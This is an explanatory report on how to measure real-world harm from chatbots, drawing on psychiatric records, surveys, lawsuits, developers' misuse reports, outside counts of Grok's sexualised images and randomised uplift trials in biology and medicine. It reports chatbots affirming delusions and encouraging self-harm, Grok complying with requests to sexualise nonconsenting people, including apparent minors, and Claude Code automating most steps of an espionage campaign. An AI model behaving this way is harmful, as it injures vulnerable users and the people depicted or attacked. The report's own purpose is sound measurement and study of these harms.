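Gazeta.Ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026) reports that the other Danish cases included six patients whose suicidal thoughts had worsened or who had asked chatbots about self-harm, and five whose eating disorders had worsened. Some of those five used chatbots to count calories compulsively. Another 32 patients had used chatbots for information about their condition or for informal support.

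These percentages do not measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominators include patients who never used one and the cases include only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, believes it found only "the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Dividing the 38 harmed patients by the 126 whose notes mention chatbots would not give the risk either, because clinicians are more likely to record a patient's use of ChatGPT if it seems to be causing trouble.

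Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The Danish 0.07% matches OpenAI's figure for users more closely, but neither match means much. OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT had affected them. The Vanderbilt team counted people already receiving mental-health care whom a chatbot appeared to have made worse, over a period of more than three years.

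The Vanderbilt study gives more detail about who was affected. Of the 28 affected patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used a chatbot without apparent harm. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Raters disagreed on about 17% of these judgements, and the rating system has not been clinically validated.

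Patients in a first episode of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots, but they may also turn to chatbots because they are becoming ill. In *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says such patients are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. If that leads them to chatbots, early psychosis would increase chatbot use even if chatbots never made anyone worse.

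Bergson and colleagues say their study design cannot establish causation, and the timing of the cases does not establish it either. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for sycophancy. But that period covers more than half of the study, and during it ChatGPT gained many users and clinicians grew more aware of the problem.

### Surveys of people who use chatbots

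Surveys can include people who never see a psychiatrist and can compare heavy users with light ones. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and screened them for early signs of psychosis. People at elevated risk were no more likely to have ever used a chatbot, but among users, 22% of those at elevated risk used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those at low risk. The share of the at-risk group who agreed with statements about delusion-related experiences with AI ranged from 13.3% to 30.7%, depending on the statement.

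The screening questionnaire classed 28% of the sample as at elevated risk, which shows how common mild warning signs are in young adults. A high score means a clinician should examine the person, not that they have psychosis. The participants were volunteers from a paid online panel, so the percentages may not hold for young Americans in general.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a similar pattern in a survey of 20,847 people. Those who used AI every day had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Each of these surveys measured use and symptoms at the same time, so the symptoms could have led to the use, the use could have worsened the symptoms, or something else, such as loneliness, could have caused both.

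*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These rates are around a hundred times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%, but that figure counts users who show signs of suicidal intent, not users whom ChatGPT encouraged. The survey also covers many chatbots and only adolescents, and it relies on their own accounts of what the chatbot had done. Researchers would need to see the conversations to check those accounts.

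### Lawsuits and single cases

Lawsuits can reveal far more about one person than a survey or a medical note. Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that, to the extent that his death can be attributed to any cause, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to it. By February 2026, a Californian court had combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement while the facts emerged.

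In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately over a range of alleged illegal conduct (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have reached a verdict in the ChatGPT mental-health cases so far.

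A trial could establish what ChatGPT wrote, what else was happening in the person's life, and whether the company should have acted differently, but not how often such harm occurs. A family can sue only if they discover the conversations, suspect a connection to the harm, and find a lawyer who will take the case, so the number of lawsuits depends on more than the number of harms.

Medical case reports have the same limitation. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They consider the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that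 such reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### How much would happen anyway

More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. In July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT. If users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 1,400 would die by suicide every week. The real number could be quite different, since users differ from the world's population in age, income and country. But with so many users, some will have talked to ChatGPT shortly before their deaths even if it made no difference to any of them.

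Suicidal thoughts and psychosis are also common without chatbots. National surveys typically find that a few per cent of adults have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300. OpenAI's weekly figures of 0.15% and 0.07% are lower, but they don't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy, because surveys ask about suicide directly, whereas OpenAI can count only users who raise it with the chatbot. The 0.15% also includes only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, which are rarer than suicidal thoughts.

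The period over which people are counted also matters. Suppose 4% of people have suicidal thoughts during a year. The share having them in any given week would be about 0.08% if each person's thoughts lasted one week, and 4% if they lasted all year. OpenAI's 0.15% falls within that range, so it is compatible with ChatGPT increasing, reducing or having no effect on the number of people who become suicidal.

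These figures could fail to show an important effect. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 14 more users would die each week, or around 700 a year. Nobody could identify those deaths among the other 1,400 a week by reading individual cases. Nor could anyone detect 14 prevented deaths a week this way, because prevented deaths leave no cases to read.

Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which could show whether a patient's symptoms or the chatbot's agreement came first. A stronger design would use a change to the model, such as the October 2025 update. If OpenAI gave such an update to a random half of its users and researchers could link those users to health records, any difference in outcomes beyond chance would be due to the update. Even with 1,400 suicides a week across all users, a year-long trial would probably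 miss a 1% change in suicides, though it would easily detect a 5% change. Small effects would be easier to detect in more common outcomes, such as hospital admissions or seeking help.

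## Harmful compliance: developers' misuse reports and an outside count

A harmful-compliance test measures how often a model helps with requests that its developer's policy forbids, such as requests for malware, a script for a romance scam or a fake nude photograph. The users who make these requests are trying to get a harmful answer, whereas people in a mental-health crisis usually are not.

Nine reporters ran a test of this kind for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of people into sexualised images, and warned it that the people had not consented. In the first round Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%), according to the security company Malwarebytes.

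The 82% is how often the behaviour occurs once somebody asks for it. To estimate harm, we also need to know how many people ask, what they do with the result, and what they could have done without the model. Developers publish some evidence on this in reports about the misuse they catch. For Grok, outsiders could count the images directly.

### How developers find and choose their cases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish accounts of people who misused their models. The September edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic warns that these are the most notable and novel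 cases it has found and "aren’t typical misuse", so the report can't be used to estimate what share of all misuse is espionage.

Developers can also report only the misuse they find or are told about. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. OpenAI began the investigation described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) after a lead from WhatsApp. Scammers who contact victims through a service that shares no leads with OpenAI are less likely to appear in its reports.

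OpenAI counts networks of accounts, and had disrupted and reported more than 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025 (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, its June 2026 report, describes two networks that probably operated from China. One wrote posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI found that neither appeared to have gained much genuine engagement, and it put the impact of the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned.

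The June report mentions that ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but not how many requests it refused or fulfilled. The published case would look much the same whether the operators obtained 100 usable comments from 110 requests or from 10,000, a difference that would matter to a safety tester.

Developers' misuse reports leave out undetected cases, and some traffic is screened less than the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A count of requests flagged by those classifiers would leave out all of these exchanges.

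A developer also sees only how its own service is used. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. When people download a model and run it themselves, there may be no company able to detect misuse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies one such setting, a 4chan board where users request fake sexual images of real people and others make them. The researchers had to collect the images from the board and use software to identify those that AI had produced or altered.

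### An espionage campaign and its victims

Anthropic's best-known case is an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to existing security-testing tools and had it work through many stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. They broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. AI CERTs, a training company, repeats Anthropic's finding that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, and adds that independent validation is limited.

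The 90% is the share of the work that the attackers automated, not a measure of how much extra damage they did. A group that automates nine-tenths of its labour could attack ten times as many organisations with the same staff, or the same number with fewer people.

Anthropic's study of accounts banned for cyber misuse, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gave this group the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, compared with 16 for the median account. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the number of techniques would not have singled the group out. The paper attributes the group's score to the way it chained techniques together. A tally of cases would count this group the same as a beginner who wants a malicious script.

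The September 2026 report gives more figures for a different group, which Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage:

| What an analyst could count | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 1 |
| Organisations targeted | More than 20 |
| Organisations whose email records the group took in one campaign | At least 8 |
| National identity records taken in one intrusion | More than 300,000 |

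Dividing 8 by 20 gives an apparent success rate of 40%, but both numbers are minimums. Anthropic also reports that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so the number of targets depends on whether a scan counts as an attempt. Attempts made without Claude may not be counted. Anthropic would also have had less reason to publish the case if the group had stolen nothing.

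The baseline, meaning the harm the group would have done without AI, is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, which was breaking into government systems long before chatbots could help, so it would probably have stolen some of this email anyway. Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, which is the subtraction in the chain formula. For this group, Anthropic describes faster work, such as automatically rebuilding malware that security products had detected, but does not estimate how many of the eight organisations would have avoided the theft if the group had not used AI.

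Accounts are also an awkward unit to count. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the victim's account could have been counted as an attacker's. The number of victims per case also varies widely. Criminals who broke into one software provider extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Some of the claimed effects rest on the criminals' word, including the ability to control electric vehicle charging at customers' homes.

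### Why the number of reported cases rises

The number of cases a developer reports is a product of several things:

**Reported cases = users × misusers per user × share detected × share published**

The invented figures below assume that the developer publishes every case it detects, so they leave out the last term. Each row after the first shows a different way reported cases could rise from 100 to 300.

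| | Users | Misusers per million users | Actual misusers | Share detected | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| More misuse | 100 million | 60 | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| More users | 300 million | 20 | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |
| Less misuse, much better detection | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

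In the last row, misuse has halved while reported cases have tripled.

US law obliges companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, so they have less freedom to select cases. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives two counts for the first halves of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 to 75,027, a factor of 79, and the pieces of content in them rose from 3,252 to 74,559, a factor of 23. According to TechStory, OpenAI attributed the increase to expanded review capacity, more places for users to upload images, and a quadrupling of weekly users. User growth alone would account for a factor of 4 in the content increase. The remaining factor of nearly 6 could come from more reviewing, more uploads or more offenders per user, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

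Anthropic's figures also rose steeply. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But the stated grounds for a ban had widened. At first Anthropic mentioned only its Usage Policy. By January 2026, when it reported the 1.45 million bans, it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude. The total now includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as bans for misuse such as writing ransomware.

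The appeals suggest that mistaken bans may have increased too. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number appealed. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 11%. It may have banned more people wrongly, or reviewed appeals more generously.

A new classifier accounts for only a small part of the rise in Anthropic's child-safety reports. In early 2025, Anthropic used only hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and reported 613 pieces of content. It later added the classifier, which recognises new material. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from the classifier and 12,614 from hash matching. The hash-matching figure alone is about 20 times the total from a year earlier. Anthropic had switched from counting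 pieces of content to counting reports, which could explain part of this increase. It may also have had more users, more uploads, wider use of hash matching, or more offenders.

Selection can change the apparent severity of misuse as well as its amount. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because their records had enough detail to map the attackers' techniques. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They conclude that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but concede that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others, the share would rise this much even if attackers' behaviour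 hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues also cite an increase in accounts asking for help with work inside a victim's network, but a detection system that had improved at spotting such requests would produce that increase too.

A developer could estimate its detection share from the leads that outsiders send. Suppose partners such as WhatsApp report 40 scam networks in a year, and the developer's own tools had already flagged 10 of them. The tools then catch about a quarter of the networks that partners know of. If that share rose to half the next year, the tools would catch twice as many networks even if misuse stayed the same. The method assumes that networks known to partners and other networks are equally easy for the developer to spot. That is doubtful, but even a rough figure would help readers interpret a rising count.

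### Adding attackers and attempts to a test result

A quantitative misuse model fills in the missing terms with estimates. For cyberattacks, the method of Murray and colleagues runs the calculation once without AI and once with it. In an invented and much simplified version:

| Per year | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
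| Successful attacks | 40 | 180 |
| Loss at $500,000 each | $20 million | $90 million |

AI adds $70 million to the annual loss. If it had changed only the chance of success, it would have added $10 million, for a total of $30 million. A test of hacking ability bears most directly on that chance. Most of the increase in this example comes from more people attacking more often, which no test of the model can measure. The table shows each assumption, so a critic who doubts that AI will attract 100 extra attackers a year can change that number and recalculate the loss.

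Experts estimate how many attackers there are and how often they try, because few people have direct evidence on either. They also have to translate a test score into a chance of success against a real company, which has staff who may notice an intrusion and defences that the test leaves out. If a model's score on a set of hacking exercises doubles, its users' success rate might double or hardly change.

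Misuse reports can narrow some of these estimates. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. A modeller could therefore assume that AI mostly helps attackers prepare. But the low figure might instead mean that Claude refused requests for help with moving between machines, that attackers used other software for this, or that Anthropic recorded such requests less fully.

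The risk scores in the same study are not suitable as inputs to an estimate of real-world harm. Guru and colleagues calculate each score by adding up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. They don't multiply these because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero, and they want their detection systems to notice that person early. They state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a score of 50 should not be treated as a 50% chance of success.

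### Counting Grok's images

On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users edit other people's photographs with Grok. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the New York Times that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

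Because the Grok account posted in public, outsiders could sample its output, which they can't do with ChatGPT or Claude. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH defined a sexualised image as a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI model sorted the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. The last column below, calculated from those counts, shows the range that random sampling alone would produce.

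| | In the sample | Share | Scaled up to all images | 95% sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Of these, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

Each sampled image represents about 231 images, so the 101 sampled images of children scale up to about 23,000. The estimate for children is less certain, with a margin of error of about 20% either way, because it is based on only 101 images.

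Mistakes by the AI model add more uncertainty to the larger figure than sampling does. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with an F1 score of 95%. F1 is an average of precision and recall that falls sharply if either is low. A score of 95% could mean perfect recall and about 90% precision, which would put the true total at about 2.7 million, or the reverse, which would put it at about 3.3 million. Both totals assume that the score refers to the "sexualised" label and holds for this sample. The range between them is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling. People checked every image that the model labelled as showing a child, which removes false alarms but does not recover images of children that the model missed.

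Two other outside counts used different definitions:

| | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to about 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear | 53% |

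The third is from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics. The report does not describe its sample as random. The first two differ less than their percentages suggest. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, or about 43% of everything Grok posted, which is close to the 41% in the New York Times.

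Other figures are much further apart. CCDH's total works out at 190 images a minute. The detection company Copyleaks reported roughly one a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative. It counted only images it considered nonconsensual, and looked only at the stream of posts it could observe. Those choices probably explain most of the gap.

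### Consent and the people in the pictures

CCDH did not examine the users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok invented. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) points out that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the subject's consent. CCDH's definition would include a picture of an imaginary woman on a beach, and a photograph of a user that Grok altered at that user's request.

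Some evidence suggests that consent was often absent. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all uses of Grok, including ordinary questions, so they don't give a rate for images. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or children with clothing removed or added. If that share applied to CCDH's three million images, more than two million would be nonconsensual, but the researcher studied posts prompting Grok, not a random sample of its images.

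Publishing a sexual image of a real person without their consent violates that person's privacy and dignity, whether or not anyone goes on to use it for blackmail. The harm is therefore more direct than with stolen credentials, which may go unused, or a false answer, which may fool nobody. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written incident database entry that does not represent the OECD's official view, treats the images as a direct harm to the rights and dignity of the people in them. One woman whose picture Grok had altered demanded on X that it delete the image immediately.

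The number of people harmed is unknown. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection were requested by 8,500 users, an average of more than two each, and several could show the same woman. Some such images would have been made without Grok, since websites for making them already existed. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest of these sites, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Some of Grok's users might have gone to a site like that instead, but many fewer would have made images if it had taken more than a one-line reply, and the images would not have appeared beneath the women's own posts.

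The counts also cover only Grok's public account and leave out images that people made privately in its app or on its website. Indicator reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### Refusals and the reporters' tests

A count of images includes only the requests that Grok fulfilled. Users made their requests in public, so some refusals were also visible in principle. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* carries a Reuters review of such requests, which found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied. In one exchange, a user asked Grok to make a woman's bikini smaller and more transparent, and Grok did not appear to respond. An outsider cannot tell whether Grok refused, a technical fault occurred or someone deleted the reply.

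The compliance rate from the reporters' tests cannot establish how many requests Grok refused. At 82%, three million images would imply about 3.7 million requests and 700,000 refusals. In the second round, five days after the first, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, which would imply about 1.5 million refusals. Both calculations assume that X's users asked for the same things as the reporters, and that Grok responded to such requests the same way before X's restrictions as after.

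The reporters designed their prompts to resemble abuse. TechStory reports that six men and three women submitted the 98 prompts across the two rounds, some with photographs of fully clothed friends and colleagues. In the 45 successful prompts from the first round, they described the subject as especially vulnerable 31 times, for instance as a survivor of abuse, and told Grok 17 times that the image would be used to degrade the person. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so the difficulty of the requests does not explain Grok's results. The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few prompts a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

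X had changed the product before the tests. On 8 or 9 January, it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, and that X would block such images where they are illegal. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", to AFP's questions about CCDH's estimate, and did not respond to the New York Times.

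Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images by the time Reuters published its results. The number of public images had fallen a long way, but Grok still complied with most of the reporters' requests. The tests could not have detected that fall, and a count of public posts would have missed what Grok would still make in private.

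## Trials that measure what people do with a model's answers

Usage logs usually end at the model's response, before the user acts on it. To measure what users do next, researchers can run a randomised trial in which they randomly assign people to work with or without a model.

Two trials, one in a biology laboratory and one in which members of the public judged medical scenarios, measured what people achieve with a model rather than how readily the model misbehaves. They show how to estimate the last term of the chain formula, which is the probability of an outcome given the model's answer, minus the baseline probability. Participants who worked without a model provide the baseline, which misuse reports and psychiatric records lack.

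### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI developers worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested part of this concern. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

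Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core sequence, and completing all three was the main measure of success. The virus was a harmless one that cannot reproduce by itself, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task:

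| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On the main measure, the group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

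Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. The second figure was clearly too high, since at a true rate of 27% about 21 of the 77 participants with models should have succeeded, and only four did. But the forecasters may have been right about how much models would multiply the baseline rate, because the ratio they predicted, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval.

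Because so few people completed the sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes both no effect and a modest reduction in success. By this estimate, an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely, at least for these participants and models.

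The researchers estimate that models make people 1.32 times as likely to succeed at the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.4 can't simply be multiplied across the three core tasks, which would give 2.7, because the same people tend to succeed at several tasks and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

Estimating harm also requires the difference between the two success rates, not their ratio. A model that multiplies novices' success rate by 1.4 adds fewer than 3 successes per 100 attempts if 6.6% succeed without it, but 20 if 50% do.

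### Test scores from the same period

Models working alone had done very well on some written biology tests and less well on others. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models it compared, including o3, beat the average human score of 40% on virology troubleshooting, but that all of them scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

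Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices similar problems to solve on a computer. With models, participants' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without them, while experts scored 31%.

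Ten people did all the written tests in the computer-based study, so it is smaller than its number of tests suggests. It still indicates that novices could get useful knowledge out of the models, so the weaker results in the laboratory are probably due partly to the laboratory setting. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text cannot.

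Success in the trial is also several steps away from an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A hypothetical fivefold effect in the laboratory therefore only roughly doubled their initial estimate. These are opinions about the remaining steps, but they show why an analyst can't multiply the risk of an attack by a trial's success ratio.

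### The public and ten medical scenarios

In medicine, researchers can get closer to the decision that matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

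When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

The participants without a model did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. If those with a model succeeded about a third of the time, those using ordinary sources succeeded a little under half the time, a difference of roughly 13 percentage points. The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose. That choice affects harm more directly than the diagnosis does, since a patient who goes to hospital will see a doctor whatever they think is wrong. But with 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points in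 either direction, which would affect a great many people if millions ask chatbots about their symptoms.

The conversations show where the information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
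| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss arose because participants left out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

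Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant included one in their final answer at most about half the time. This figure, a rough estimate of the probability of the outcome given the answer, comes from dividing the last row of the table by the one above. The true share is lower if some participants thought of a relevant condition without the model's help. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

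An analyst who took the models' 94.9% as the chance that a user would end up with a relevant diagnosis would overestimate it almost threefold. Estimates that rely on one model to play the user of another can also be misleading. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did well in different scenarios than people did.

### From an answer to an outcome

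Although most of these participants lost the benefit of good answers, people can also ignore a model's bad answers. Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes, and one withheld a symptom to test what the model suggested. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them. Models alone usually scored higher than people using them, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, people using models scored 28% and the models alone averaged 11%. An evaluation of a model by itself may therefore overstate or understate what happens when people use it.

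Failing to use a model's correct answer can reduce or increase harm, depending on what the person is trying to do. Someone who can't turn the answer into working laboratory technique is less dangerous as a result, but a patient who overlooks a correct diagnosis may be worse off.

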